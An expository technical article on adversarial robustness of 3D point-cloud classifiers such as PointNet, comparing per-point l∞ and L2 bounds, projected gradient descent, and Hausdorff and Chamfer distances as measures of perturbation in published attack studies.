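# Per-point l∞ bounds on 3D point clouds, the Hausdorff distance and geometric transformations

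## Point clouds, the networks that classify them, and what an attacker may change

A point cloud is a finite set of points in three-dimensional space that traces the surface of an object or a scene. Software stores it as an N × 3 array in which each row holds one point's x, y and z coordinates. Neural networks can classify the object from this array, but since about 2018 researchers have known that small, deliberate changes to the points can make these networks misclassify it. A network's robustness therefore depends on which changes count as small. To define this, researchers limit one of three things: how far each point moves, the Hausdorff distance (roughly, the greatest distance from any point in one set to the nearest point in the other), or the parameters of a transformation, such as a rotation angle, that moves all points together.

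### Where point clouds come from, and why their order means nothing

Some sensors produce point clouds directly. A LiDAR unit, the scanner on many self-driving cars, sends out laser pulses and computes from each reflection where the pulse struck a surface. A depth camera such as Microsoft's Kinect measures the distance to the nearest surface along each line of sight. The point clouds in research benchmarks usually come from a program that scatters points over a mesh, a surface of flat triangles that a designer has drawn on a computer.

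The array stores the points in some order, but that order carries no information. Shuffling the rows of a chair's array leaves the same chair. A classifier should therefore be permutation invariant, meaning that it gives the same answer for all N! possible orders of N points. A typical cloud of 1,024 points has more than 10^2600 orders.

Qi, Su and colleagues (2016), in *PointNet*, compared several ways of making a network's output independent of the order of the points. An ordinary network given the points unsorted classified 24.2% of test objects correctly. Sorting the points first raised accuracy to only 45.0%, because no rule for sorting points in space stays stable when the points move a little. A recurrent network, which reads its input as a sequence, reached 78.5%. The best method, at 87.1%, applied the same function to each point separately and then kept the largest value of each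 output across the points.

### PointNet step by step

That last design is the core of PointNet. It works as follows.

1. A small auxiliary network, the T-net, computes a 3 × 3 matrix from the whole cloud. PointNet multiplies every point by this matrix, which is meant to bring the object into a standard pose.
2. A multi-layer perceptron (a stack of simple layers, each of which forms weighted sums of its inputs and sets negative results to zero) turns the three coordinates of a point into 1,024 numbers, the point's features. The same perceptron, with the same weights, processes every point and has no access to the others. Partway through, a second T-net supplies a 64 × 64 matrix that does for the features what the first did for the coordinates.
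3. Max pooling keeps, for each of the 1,024 features, the largest value that any point attains, and discards the rest. Whatever the number of points and whatever their order, the result is one vector of 1,024 numbers.
4. A final perceptron turns this vector into one score per category, and the highest score is the prediction.

Leaving the T-nets aside, the network computes

f(S) = γ( max over x in S of h(x) ),

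where S is the point set, h is the per-point perceptron, the maximum runs over each feature separately, and γ is the final classifier. The T-nets matter less than the rest: with both of them accuracy rises from 87.1% to 89.2%.

Max pooling keeps only the largest value of each feature across all points. Suppose point A has features (0.9, 0.1, 0.5), B has (0.3, 0.7, 0.2) and C has (0.4, 0.6, 0.1). The pooled vector is (0.9, 0.7, 0.5), with the first and third entries from A and the second from B. Deleting C leaves this vector unchanged, and so does moving C, as long as its features stay at or below 0.9, 0.7 and 0.5 respectively.

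A and B are the critical points of this cloud, the points that supply the maxima. Qi and colleagues prove that every cloud S has a critical set and a larger "upper-bound shape", and that any cloud containing the first and staying inside the second gets exactly the same output as S. The critical set is formed by picking one point that attains the maximum for each pooled feature, so it has at most as many points as there are pooled features. The upper-bound shape consists of every location in space where no feature exceeds its pooled value, so adding points there cannot change the maxima.

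The bound on the number of critical points does not guarantee that any points are redundant, since a network with 1,024 pooled features could in principle make every point in a 1,024-point cloud critical. In practice, the critical points roughly trace the skeleton of the object, and many other points are redundant. Accuracy fell by only 3.8 percentage points when half of the points were missing at random.

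Lorenz, Ruoss and colleagues (2021) note in *Robustness Certification for Point Cloud Models* that this guarantee holds for the particular clouds between the two sets and does not cover adversarial changes. If an attacker moves a critical point even slightly, the resulting cloud no longer contains the critical set, so the theorem does not apply to it. The T-nets weaken the guarantee further, because a changed point can alter the matrices that multiply all the others.

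The theorem is also specific to this kind of network. Of PointNet's successors, PointNet++ applies PointNet repeatedly to nested neighbourhoods of points, and DGCNN computes features from pairs of neighbouring points. In both, a pooled feature depends on more than one input point. These three networks are still the usual targets. For example, *APC* (Jung, Kim and colleagues, 2026), which proposes a new defence, tests on only these three.

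### ModelNet40 and the unit sphere

Most of the experiments use ModelNet40, which originated in *3D ShapeNets* (2014). Wu, Song and colleagues collected 151,128 computer-aided design models in 660 categories from online repositories. They paid crowd workers to check that each model matched its label, then went through the models themselves to remove stray items, such as a floor or a person standing beside the object. They chose 40 common categories for their experiments. The version now in general use has 12,311 models, with 9,843 for training and 2,468 for testing.

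Most later work prepares point clouds as Qi and colleagues did. They sample 1,024 points from each mesh, uniformly by surface area, and rescale the cloud to fit into a sphere of radius 1. After this step the cloud has no physical units, and a displacement is a fraction of the object's size. A budget of 0.05 is 5% of the sphere's radius. That is 12 centimetres for a car whose farthest point lies 2.4 metres from its centre, and 3 millimetres for a cup whose farthest point lies 6 centimetres from its centre. The same budget would correspond to a different physical distance in a study that scaled its clouds differently.

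The budget can also be compared with the gaps between points. If 1,024 points lay at random over the whole unit sphere, the average distance from a point to its nearest neighbour would be about 0.055. Points on an object with less surface area would be closer together. A budget of 0.05 is therefore small compared with the object but quite large compared with the spacing between points, and a point that uses all of it may land about where its neighbour was.

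However, it is not large compared with ordinary noise. The standard PointNet training recipe jitters every point with Gaussian noise of standard deviation 0.02. If that figure is per coordinate, a point typically moves by about 0.035. An attack differs from this jitter mainly in that the attacker chooses the direction in which each point moves.

### Adversarial examples and threat models

An adversarial example is an input that someone has modified to make a model misclassify it. The attack is untargeted if the attacker accepts any wrong label, and targeted if they want a particular one.

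A threat model specifies which modified inputs the attacker may use and what the attacker knows. *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses on 3D Point Cloud Classification*, a survey by Naderi and Bajić (2023), calls an attacker white-box if they know the network's architecture and all its parameters, and black-box if they can only submit inputs and observe outputs. A white-box attacker can compute the gradient, which gives the direction to move each coordinate so that the network's error grows fastest.

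The usual score is the attack success rate, the percentage of attempts that succeed. Liu, Yu and Su (2019), in *Extending Adversarial Attacks and Defenses to Deep 3D Point Cloud Classifiers*, ran a white-box, untargeted attack that moves every point along its own gradient, with a budget of 0.05 per point. On ModelNet40, one step fooled PointNet in 40.0% of cases and ten steps in 88.1%.

Studies calculate such rates differently, so comparing them takes some care. Liu and colleagues attacked only clouds that the network had classified correctly. Xiang, Qi and Li (2018) describe *Generating 3D Adversarial Point Clouds* as the first extensive study of such attacks. They tried to make the network misclassify each of 250 test objects as each of nine other categories, for a total of 2,250 targeted attempts. Jung and colleagues report accuracy after the attack, so the errors include clouds the network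 would have misclassified anyway. By that measure, an undefended PointNet averages 6.0% over eleven white-box attacks.

An attack's success depends heavily on what the attacker knows about the network. Xiang and colleagues reached 100% success against PointNet by shifting points. When they gave the same clouds to other networks, only 3.9% fooled PointNet++ and 1.9% fooled DGCNN, even counting any wrong label as a success. The limit on changes to the input matters at least as much. Without one, an attacker could replace a chair with a table and succeed every time.

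### Four ways to change a cloud

An attacker can shift the existing points, moving each point x_i to x_i + δ_i while keeping the number of points the same. This is the most widely studied kind of attack and the one a per-point bound applies to most directly.

An attacker can also add k points to the cloud, giving N + k in total, and leave the original points unchanged. Xiang and colleagues started the extra points at the positions of critical points, where a small move is most likely to affect the classification, and then used an optimiser to shift them. They also tried placing compact clusters of 32 added points near the object. Their targeted attacks succeeded in 78.8% of attempts with one cluster and 99.3% with three.

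An attacker can also delete points. Zheng, Chen and colleagues (2018), in *PointCloud Saliency Maps*, score each point by how much the network's error would grow without it, then delete the points with the highest scores. Deleting 200 of 1,024 points this way cut PointNet's accuracy on ModelNet40 to 44.3%, compared with 87.7% when the 200 points were chosen at random and 58.1% when they were chosen by the critical-set theory. Membership of the critical set is therefore only a rough guide to a point's importance. Xiang and colleagues rule out removal in their threat model so that the points still cover the object's surface.

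Because PointNet uses max pooling, adding a point can only raise the pooled features, removing a point can only lower them, and shifting a point can do both, at least in the core network without the T-nets.

The remaining option is to transform the whole cloud, using a few shared parameters that determine where every point goes. A rotation has three, one angle for each axis. Lorenz and colleagues also consider twisting, tapering and shearing, which bend or skew the object. Rotation is the most natural case because it leaves the shape intact. An attacker can also cause it without touching the object, and *TPC* (2022), a framework for proving robustness to such transformations, mentions changes to the position or orientation of the sensor. In *On Isometry Robustness of Deep 3D Point Cloud Models under Adversarial Attacks*, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2020) searched over rotation angles with only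 black-box access. They fooled every network they tested, each on more than 95% of ModelNet40 clouds, within ten tries per cloud.

### Why the measure from images does not simply carry over

Before anyone attacked point clouds, research on adversarial images had a standard way of keeping changes small by limiting how much the value of each pixel could change. This works because each pixel has a fixed place on a grid. The pixel in row 10, column 20 of the altered image corresponds to the pixel in the same position in the original, and only its brightness or colour can differ. The number of pixels does not change.

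A point has no such fixed place, because its coordinates are the data and changing them moves the point. Pairing old and new points by row can also show movement when the set of points has not changed. Take a cloud with two points, (0, 0, 0) and (1, 0, 0), and swap its rows. Compared row by row, each point has moved a distance of 1, but the set is the same and a permutation-invariant network returns the same output. If the attacker adds or removes points, a row-by-row comparison is not defined, which is why Naderi and Bajić reserve it for shift attacks and use the Hausdorff distance and similar measures for the others.

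The Hausdorff distance suits point clouds because it compares sets and ignores row order. It is also part of the theory of PointNet. Qi and colleagues prove that, with enough pooled features, the network can approximate any function of point sets that is continuous with respect to this distance. But the distance still compares positions in space, which a transformation can change a great deal without changing the object. Rotating a chair by 90 degrees about its vertical axis moves a point at distance 1 from the axis by 1.41, about 28 times a budget of 0.05, although every distance within the chair stays the same.

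Each of these limits defines a set of permitted inputs, so a claim of robustness under one limit applies under another only to the inputs that both permit. When do a per-point bound, a Hausdorff bound and a bound on a transformation allow the same inputs?

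## Bounding how far each point may move

The per-point bound is the easiest of these limits to state and to build into an attack, but it has several versions. The displacements δ_i of all N points form an N × 3 array, Δ. Researchers measure its size with three different norms, and papers tend to use ε for the limit in all three cases.

### Three norms and the factors between them

- The per-point l∞ bound limits every coordinate of every point: no entry of Δ may exceed ε in size. Each point can then go anywhere in a cube of side 2ε around its old position.
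- The per-point Euclidean bound limits the straight-line distance that each point moves, √(δ_x² + δ_y² + δ_z²), to ε. Each point can go anywhere in a ball of radius ε.
- The global L2 bound limits the square root of the sum of the squares of all 3N entries of Δ, also called the Frobenius norm. All the points draw on this one budget.

Liu and colleagues describe all three bounds as balls of radius ε in different numbers of dimensions: one for a coordinate, three for a point and 3N for the whole cloud. If k numbers are each at most ε in size, the square root of the sum of their squares is at most √k·ε, and it equals √k·ε when all k are at the limit. Under the l∞ bound, a point can therefore move up to √3·ε, and the global norm over all 3N coordinates can reach √(3N)·ε. Under the per-point Euclidean bound, the global norm can reach √N·ε. For 1,024 points, √N is 32 and √(3N) is about 55.4, which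 gives the following maxima for ε = 0.05.

| Bound, with ε = 0.05 | Change in one coordinate | Movement of one point | Global L2 norm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Per-point l∞ | 0.05 | 0.087 | 2.77 |
| Per-point Euclidean | 0.05 | 0.05 | 1.60 |
| Global L2 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 |

The ball fits inside the cube, so a network that withstands every change in the cube also withstands every change in the ball with the same ε. Robustness within a ball of radius 0.05 guarantees robustness only within a smaller cube, with ε = 0.05/√3, or about 0.029. The attack by Liu and colleagues that fooled PointNet in 88.1% of cases used the ball, so the cube with the same ε would have allowed it a wider range of changes.

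A global budget limits the movement of any single point only loosely. Liu and colleagues set theirs to 1. If all 1,024 points share it equally, each moves 0.031, but one point could also use all of it and move by the full radius of the unit sphere. Two changes with similar global norms can also be very different. In each of ten steps, another of their attacks picks the point with the most influence on the classification and shifts each of its three coordinates by 0.5, which moves the point 0.87, most of the sphere's radius. If the ten points are all different, the global norm is √10 × 0.87, or 2.74. Liu and colleagues measured an average of 2.6. Moving all 1,024 points to corners of their cubes with ε = 0.05 gives a similar norm of 2.77, but it only roughens the whole object slightly.

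### The cube depends on the choice of axes

If an attacker displaces one point of a chair by (0.05, 0.05, 0.05), the point moves a Euclidean distance of about 0.087, which the l∞ bound with ε = 0.05 allows. Rotating the chair and its displaced point together until the displacement lies along the x axis changes the displacement to (0.087, 0, 0). This breaks the bound, although the rotation changes only the chair's orientation and not its shape.

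The Euclidean bound does not have this defect, because rotation preserves lengths. The global L2 norm is also independent of the axes, since it depends only on the lengths of the displacements.

The problem hardly arises for images, because rotating the axes of a space of brightness values has no physical meaning. The axes of a point cloud come from a mesh file or from how someone mounted a sensor, so a claim of robustness within the cube applies to an object in one particular pose.

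The cube allows every displacement of length ε or less, whatever the pose, and none longer than √3·ε. For lengths in between, whether a displacement is allowed depends on its direction. The ball of radius ε fills only π/6, or about 52%, of the cube's volume, so a large part of the cube lies in this range. A result for the cube can be restated without reference to axes only for displacements within the ball.

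### Projected gradient descent

The standard white-box attack under a per-point bound is projected gradient descent (PGD). The attacker wants to increase the loss J, a number that measures how badly the network does on the correct label. For a small displacement δ of a point whose gradient is g, the loss changes by roughly g·δ, the sum of the products of their coordinates. Within the cube this sum is largest at a corner, where each coordinate has moved by the full ε in the direction that its gradient favours. This is why the attack uses only the sign of the gradient. In the version that Naderi and Bajić describe, the attacker starts from the original cloud and repeats three operations:

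1. Compute the gradient of J for every coordinate of every point.
2. Replace each entry of the gradient by its sign (+1, −1 or 0), multiply by a step size α and add the result to the cloud.
3. Clip the cloud: if a coordinate is now more than ε from its original value, set it to the nearest value within the limit.

In one line, with P for the original cloud and P_t for the cloud after t steps,

P_(t+1) = clip_(P,ε)( P_t + α · sign(∇J(P_t)) ).

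If a point starts at (0.30, 0.10, −0.20), with ε = 0.05 and α = 0.02, and its gradient stays at (2.0, −0.1, 0.4), the first step moves it to (0.32, 0.08, −0.18). The third step would take each coordinate 0.06 from its start, beyond the limit of 0.05, so clipping leaves the point at (0.35, 0.05, −0.15). The point has moved equally far along every axis, although the gradient is twenty times as large along x as along y, and its direction of travel is about 45 degrees from the gradient.

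The Euclidean version changes two of these operations. The attacker divides each point's gradient by its length, which preserves its direction, instead of taking signs. If a point's total displacement is longer than ε, the attacker scales it down to length ε instead of clipping coordinates. In the example, the point ends at about (0.349, 0.098, −0.190), having moved almost entirely along x. For the global L2 bound, the attacker divides the whole gradient array by its norm and rescales the whole array Δ in the same way.

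Liu and colleagues preferred these two versions to the sign step. If a point's gradient has no zero entries, a single sign step can move the point in only eight directions, along the diagonals of the cube. But in preliminary tests, the iterative attacks succeeded about equally often under all three constraints. This may be because they take repeated steps, so a point whose gradient changes sign between steps can end up between the diagonals.

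The choice affects the cloud's appearance more. The global version gives most of the budget to points with large gradients, which can then become visible outliers. The per-point Euclidean version moves every point with a non-zero gradient by the same distance, regardless of the gradient's size. In PointNet, a point that supplies no maximum has a gradient of zero, so the attack has no direction to move it in. If every point moved by one step of length 0.05, the global norm would be 1.6. Liu and colleagues measured an average of 1.2, which is consistent with about 580 of the 1,024 points moving.

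An attacker can also keep each point inside its cube without clipping, by writing each coordinate's displacement as δ = ε·tanh(w), where w can take any value. Since tanh lies between −1 and 1, every w gives an allowed cloud, and an ordinary optimiser can search over w. But the gradient shrinks near the faces of the cube. At δ = 0.99ε, a small change in w has only 2% of the effect that it has at the centre, and no finite w reaches the face. For the ball, the substitution δ_i = ε·tanh(|w_i|)·w_i/|w_i| bounds the length of each point's displacement in the same way.

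Clipping and the tanh substitution enforce a hard bound, so the attacker cannot exceed ε. Many attacks instead use a soft penalty. They minimise the distance between the original and altered clouds plus a term that is positive until the network gives the wrong answer. These attacks set no ε, so the size of the change is one of their results.

### What the bound takes for granted

All three norms compare the clouds row by row, so the clouds must be the same size and their rows must correspond. *AdvPC* (Hamdi, Rojas and colleagues, 2019) states this requirement explicitly, and *Eidos* (Zhang, Cheng and colleagues, 2024), a framework for making attacks harder to notice, defines the norm under the same condition. In an experiment, the condition holds automatically because the attacker makes the new cloud by moving the points of the old one. Two scans of the same chair have no such pairing because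 the scanner hits different spots each time, so the difference between them is undefined under a per-point bound, even if both describe the chair perfectly.

The bound requires clouds of equal size, so it excludes even some changes that cannot affect the network. For example, adding an exact copy of an existing point does not change any maximum in PointNet or the output, but Δ has no row for the extra point.

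Finally, the bound lets every point move independently, so the allowed clouds include every combination of one position from each of the N cubes. Neighbouring points can move in opposite directions, which turns a smooth tabletop into a rough layer up to 2ε thick. Few natural errors look like this. A badly calibrated sensor, for example, tends to displace many points together, but the bound does not favour such joint movements. With ε = 0.05, it allows a shift of the whole chair by 0.05 along x and forbids a shift by 0.06, although neither changes the chair's shape. The permitted shift also has the same size under this bound as the roughened tabletop.

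A per-point bound also doesn't limit how many points move. Tang, Hao and colleagues (2025), in *Less Is More*, treat this number as a separate measure. Their attack searches for small groups of points that affect the loss more when moved together than their separate displacements would suggest. On ModelNet40 it succeeded every time, changing 34 of 1,024 points for PointNet and 62 for DGCNN. Under the l∞ norm, a cloud with 34 displaced points is as far from the original as one with 1,024 if the largest coordinate change is the same.

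### The budget and the gaps between points

For N random points on the unit sphere, the mean distance from a point to its nearest neighbour is close to √(π/N), which is 0.055 for N = 1,024. The region of the sphere within a straight-line distance r of a given point has area πr², out of a total of 4π, so another random point falls outside it with probability 1 − r²/4. All N − 1 other points fall outside it with probability (1 − r²/4)^(N−1), and integrating this over r gives the mean distance.

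A movement of 0.05 is thus about nine tenths of the average gap. By the same formula, 47% of the points have a neighbour within 0.05, so the attacker could move any of them onto that neighbour. Within 0.1, 92% have a neighbour, and the attacker could move both points to meet halfway.

On other surfaces, the mean gap is roughly half the square root of the area per point. It is about 0.028 for an object with a quarter of the sphere's area, or for a sphere with four times as many points. Either way, ε = 0.05 lets a point move well past its nearest neighbour. A budget is therefore incomplete without the number of points, even when two studies scale their objects the same way.

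In one of their attacks, Liu and colleagues limited each point's displacement to the mean nearest-neighbour distance of the clean cloud, on top of a global budget of 1. The attack's success rate against PointNet on ModelNet40 fell from 90.1% to 77.0%, and against PointNet++ from 96.4% to 91.2%. Moving each point no farther than the average gap between neighbours is evidently enough to fool both networks most of the time.

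The direction of a movement also matters, but none of the three norms accounts for it. A point that slides along the surface by one gap changes only how evenly the points cover the object, while one that moves the same distance outwards leaves the object. When Liu and colleagues forced every displaced point back onto the mesh triangle it came from, the attack's success rate fell to 26.0% for PointNet and 24.5% for PointNet++. Part of this drop occurs because the projection also shortens the displacements. On a 16-category subset, the average global norm for PointNet was 0.2 with the projection and 0.6 without it. But larger budgets did not restore the attack, whose success rate levelled off at about 30% to 40%. Much of the attack's power seems to come from moving points off the surface.

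### AdvPC: an early attack with explicit budgets

Hamdi and colleagues fixed the budget in advance so that they could compare attacks under the same limit, and they projected every attack back into it after each step. They define the l∞ distance as the largest change in any coordinate of any point, so bounding it confines each point to a cube around its original position. Their L2 distance is measured over the whole cloud. The l∞ budgets run from 0.01 to 0.75 and the L2 budgets from 0.1 to 7.0. They chose these ranges so that attacks could reach 100% success on the network under attack with some budget left for fooling other networks.

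AdvPC adds to the attack an autoencoder, a network that compresses a cloud and then rebuilds it. The attacker looks for a displacement that fools the classifier both directly and after rebuilding, with weights of 0.75 and 0.25 on the two aims. The idea is that a displacement that still works after rebuilding exploits the shape of the data more than the quirks of one network. The table gives the percentage of 250 test objects that each network misclassified in the untargeted, white-box setting.

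| Network | l∞, ε = 0.18 | l∞, ε = 0.45 | Global L2, ε = 1.8 | Global L2, ε = 4.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PointNet | 98.8 | 98.8 | 98.0 | 98.8 |
| PointNet++, single-scale | 99.2 | 99.2 | 96.4 | 98.8 |
| PointNet++, multi-scale | 97.2 | 98.0 | 94.8 | 98.4 |
| DGCNN | 94.8 | 97.2 | 85.2 | 98.8 |

Such rates make the networks hard to tell apart, and they were obtained with large budgets. With ε = 0.18 a point can move 0.31, more than five times the average gap on the sphere. With ε = 0.45 it can move 0.78, and with the largest budget, 0.75, it can move 1.30, more than the radius of the sphere.

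The larger budgets make more sense for testing transfer, meaning success against a network that the attacker did not use to compute the attack. At ε = 0.18, AdvPC clouds made for DGCNN fooled PointNet in 19.6% of cases and single-scale PointNet++ in 64.4%. The earlier attack by Xiang and colleagues, which Hamdi and colleagues projected into the same cube, reached 9.2% and 31.2%. Raising ε to 0.45 increased AdvPC's rate against PointNet to 32.8% but did not change its rate against single-scale PointNet++.

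The attacks also used much less of their budget than they could have. In one comparison on PointNet, an attack without the autoencoder had an l∞ budget of 0.1 and succeeded every time. Its largest coordinate change was only 0.04, and its global norm was 0.55, about a tenth of the 5.5 that the budget allowed, partly because the procedure tries a tighter limit once it has found a successful attack. With a global L2 budget of 1.8 instead, the attack again always succeeded, but its largest coordinate change was 0.09 and its global norm was 0.38. Compared with the global bound, the l∞ bound led to smaller individual movements spread over more of the cloud, with a larger total. A success rate at a stated ε therefore shows that ε was enough for the attacker, but not how much of it the attacker needed.

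### Budgets in recent papers

Recent work has not settled on a standard ε. Jung and colleagues (2026) still test against PGD and AdvPC on clouds of 1,024 points, but they give no numerical budget for either attack in the main text. They report that PGD reduces undefended PointNet to 11.7% accuracy and PointNet++ to 48.2%. Without ε, readers can compare the two networks under this attack but cannot tell how large a displacement the networks fail to withstand.

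Tang and colleagues use a soft penalty in their attack. To compare it with attacks that move most of the points, such as PGD, they tune each method to its highest success rate and then measure how much it distorts the clouds. Zhang and colleagues also minimise distortion. Their attack follows the gradient until the network makes an error, then reduces the distance while trying to preserve that error. They argue that no single distance matches what people notice, so they combine the L2 norm with other measures, including the Hausdorff distance. The meaning of ε also varies between papers. It is the step size in *Eidos* and a tolerance of 10⁻⁶ in the rule for selecting points in *Less Is More*.

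Minimising the distance can in principle be more informative than fixing ε. If a study recorded the smallest successful l∞ change found for each object, a reader could calculate the success rate at any ε by counting the objects below it. An average distance or a distance in another norm does not allow this. Proofs of robustness need ε to be fixed in advance, and researchers have obtained them for much smaller values, such as 0.01.

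## The Hausdorff distance as a measure of perturbation

The Hausdorff distance compares each point with the nearest point in the other cloud, so it doesn't need the row-by-row pairing that a per-point bound relies on. Researchers have defined it in several ways, which can give very different values for the same two clouds.

### Nearest-point distances in a cloud of four points

Start with the distance from a point a to the nearest point of a set B. The directed Hausdorff distance from A to B is the largest of these distances over all the points of A:

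h(A, B) = max over a in A of ( min over b in B of |a − b| ).

Swapping A and B can change the result, so the symmetric Hausdorff distance takes the larger of the two:

H(A, B) = max( h(A, B), h(B, A) ).

The directed Chamfer distance averages the nearest-point distances instead of taking the largest:

c(A, B) = (1/|A|) · sum over a in A of ( min over b in B of |a − b| ),

where |A| is the number of points in A. To make it two-way, most papers add c(A, B) and c(B, A).

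Suppose a cloud S consists of the four corners of a square, and an attacker moves three of them to make S′.

| Corner | Old position | New position | New point to nearest old point | Old point to nearest new point |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (0, 0, 0) | (0.1, 0, 0) | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| B | (1, 0, 0) | (1, 0, 0) | 0 | 0 |
| C | (1, 1, 0) | (1, 1, 0.2) | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| D | (0, 1, 0) | (0.7, 1, 0) | 0.3 | 0.7 |

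The directed Hausdorff distance is 0.3 from new to old and 0.7 from old to new, so the symmetric distance is 0.7. The directed Chamfer distances are 0.15 and 0.25, which add up to 0.40.

Only D makes the two directions differ. It has moved 0.7, but it is now just 0.3 from the old position of C, and that is all the new-to-old distance registers. The old-to-new distance registers the corner that D left empty. (If no point moves farther than some distance d, neither direction can exceed d.)

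In general, the new-to-old distance detects stray points and the old-to-new distance detects missing parts. If the attacker keeps the square unchanged and adds a fifth point at (1, 1, 0.3), the new-to-old distance is 0.3 and the old-to-new distance is 0. If the attacker deletes D instead, the new-to-old distance is 0 and the old-to-new distance is 1.

The symmetric Hausdorff distance also obeys the triangle inequality, so two successive changes of 0.05 leave a cloud at most 0.10 from the original. The Chamfer distance doesn't obey it. On a line, the sets {0} and {1} each have a two-way Chamfer distance of 0.5 from the set {0, 1}, but the Chamfer distance between {0} and {1} is 2.

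### Adding points under two different penalties

When Xiang and colleagues shifted points, they measured the change with the L2 norm, because every new point had an old partner. For added points they used the Hausdorff and Chamfer distances, in the new-to-old direction only and with every distance squared. Their Hausdorff distance is

D_H(S, S′) = max over y in S′ of ( min over x in S of |x − y|² ).

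The measure omits the distance from the old points to the new cloud because the attack leaves every old point in place. Each old point is at distance 0 from itself in the new cloud, so this term would always be zero.

The attack minimises the sum

f(x′) + λ · D(x, x′),

where D is the chosen distance. The term f is the amount by which the highest score of any other category exceeds the score of the target category, or zero if the target is already ahead. If the attacker wants "chair", and the network scores the cloud 5 for "table" and 3 for "chair", f is 2. Once "chair" is ahead, only the distance is left to reduce.

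If the weight λ is too small, the changes become obvious, and if it is too large, the attack fails. Xiang and colleagues ran a ten-step binary search for λ in each attack and kept the successful cloud with the smallest distance.

The extra points start as copies of critical points, and many hardly move. Xiang and colleagues therefore counted a point as added only if it was critical in the new cloud and had moved more than 0.01. The table gives averages over all pairs of original and target categories, except in the last row, which comes from their supplementary material.

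| | Hausdorff penalty | Chamfer penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Success rate against PointNet | 100% | 100% |
| Mean distance, squared | 0.0105 | 0.00027 |
| Points added | 88 | 51 |
| Largest distance from a point to the object | 0.18 | 0.42 |

The Hausdorff penalty left more displaced points than the Chamfer penalty, but the farthest of them was less than half as far from the object. The Hausdorff distance is a maximum, so once one point is 0.15 from the object, all the others can move out to 0.15 without increasing it. The Chamfer distance is an average, so every displaced point increases it and the attack displaces fewer of them, but a single distant point adds little. In a cloud of 1,100 points, one point at 0.42 adds only 0.42²/1,100, or 0.00016, to the squared Chamfer distance.

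In pictures of an attacked bottle, the Chamfer version has more obvious outliers than the Hausdorff version. Xiang and colleagues kept the Hausdorff penalty for this reason, although its numbers look worse, and they suggest that an attacker could combine the two.

These values are easy to misread because they are squared. A squared distance of 0.0025 is a distance of 0.05. The mean Hausdorff value of 0.0105 corresponds to a distance of about 0.10, which is twice a budget of 0.05, even though 0.0105 is the smaller number. Likewise, a limit of 0.05 on the squared distance would let a point lie 0.22 from the object.

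The Chamfer distance has no exact conversion, because the average of the squares is not the square of the average. In the four-point example, the squared new-to-old distances average 0.035, which has a square root of 0.19, while the plain average is 0.15.

### Clusters and small aeroplanes

To keep added clusters compact and close to the object, Xiang and colleagues combined each cluster's Chamfer distance to the object with the largest distance between any two points in the cluster. They took 32 critical points from each of eight objects in the target category, grouped the points that lay close together and started the attack from the largest groups.

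A single cluster had to be large, with its farthest points 0.54 apart on average, compared with 0.18 when the attack could use three clusters. The single cluster's mean squared Chamfer distance was 0.137, so its points were typically about 0.37 from the object, more than a third of the sphere's radius. For the hardest pair of categories, the attack succeeded with one cluster in only 4% of attempts.

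They also tried adding miniature aeroplanes of 64 points each, which might pass for small drones hovering near the object. Adding one aeroplane succeeded in 54.6% of attempts, adding two in 93.8% and adding three in 97.3%.

These detached shapes transferred better than scattered points. Three clusters made for PointNet also fooled a second PointNet, trained from different starting weights, in 48.3% of cases, and DGCNN in 16.9%. For points added under the Hausdorff penalty, the rates were 7.4% and 6.8%. Keeping added points close to the object seems to reduce transfer, although clusters and scattered points differ in more than their distance from it.

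### A gradient that reaches one pair of points at a time

The Hausdorff distance is awkward to use as a penalty because its gradient is almost entirely zero. In the four-point example, the new-to-old distance of 0.3 depends only on the new position of D and the old position of C. Moving any of the other three points slightly doesn't change it, so the penalty pulls D towards C and has no effect on the others.

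In a cloud of 1,024 points, the penalty likewise pulls back only the farthest point at each step, while the attack's other term can move all the rest. Once another point becomes the farthest, the gradient switches to that one. The Chamfer distance has a gradient for every displaced point at every step, although averaging makes each one small. With squared distances, the pull on each point is also proportional to how far it has moved.

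*Geometric Adversarial Attacks and Defenses on 3D Point Clouds* (2020) describes an attack that makes an autoencoder rebuild a different object from the one it received. The attack penalises the average nearest-point distance, which leaves a few points off the surface. To remove them, the researchers added the largest squared nearest-point distance to the penalty. The new term made no difference at a weight of 0.001, but at 0.1 the number of off-surface points rose, reaching 30 in one version of the attack, and the autoencoder's output matched the intended object less well. The researchers concluded that the term restricted the search too much, and left it out.

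A hard limit avoids the gradient problem, because the largest distance is at most ε exactly when every distance is at most ε. In the new-to-old direction, an attacker can therefore check and correct each point separately, as in projected gradient descent. In the old-to-new direction, the attacker has to consider the points together, because a point can move more than ε from its original position only if another point ends up within ε of that position.

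*Adversarial Attack by Limited Point Cloud Surface Modifications* (2021) imposes a hard limit, requiring each added point to stay within ε of the nearest original point. According to the paper, this can trap the search at a bad local maximum, where no small permitted move helps the attacker although a better position exists elsewhere.

### Measuring to the surface instead of the sampled points

All the distances so far depend on where the original points happen to lie. With 1,024 random points on the unit sphere, about 53% of the surface is more than 0.05 from the nearest point, by the formula given earlier for the gaps between points. A point that moves along the sphere into one of these gaps exceeds a Hausdorff limit of 0.05 even though it is still on the object's surface.

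Two independent samples of the same sphere, with 1,024 points each, typically have a directed Hausdorff distance of about 0.17. This is more than three times the 0.05 limit, even though the object has not changed. The problem shrinks with more points. At 4,096 points, only 8% of the surface is more than 0.05 from a sampled point.

Liu, Yu and Su (2019), in *Adversarial Shape Perturbations on 3D Point Clouds*, measure to the object's surface instead. These are the same researchers who ran the per-point attacks in the previous section. Their attacker has only the point cloud, so the attack first reconstructs a surface by joining nearby points into triangles. It then requires every new point to lie within τ = 0.05 of this surface. The distance is unsquared and runs from new to old only. The attack repeats three operations twenty times:

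1. Move the points along the gradient, with a global L2 norm of at most 0.05 per step.
2. Find the place on the surface nearest to each point. To do this, drop a perpendicular from the point to the plane of each triangle, move the foot of the perpendicular to the triangle's edge if it falls outside, and keep the nearest result.
3. If the point is farther than τ from that place, pull it back until it is exactly τ away.

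Suppose a point starts at (0.10, 0.20, 0) on a flat tabletop at height 0, and the gradient steps move it to (0.30, 0.20, 0.08). The nearest point on the tabletop is (0.30, 0.20, 0), so the attack lowers the point to (0.30, 0.20, 0.05). The point is now 0.21 from where it started but only 0.05 from the surface, because moving 0.20 along the tabletop doesn't add to its distance from the surface.

The steps limit sliding because their combined global norm is at most 1. If all 1,024 points share this budget equally, none can move far enough to reach the surface limit. The limit starts to matter when the attack concentrates on fewer points, since fewer than 400 points sharing the budget equally could each move more than 0.05.

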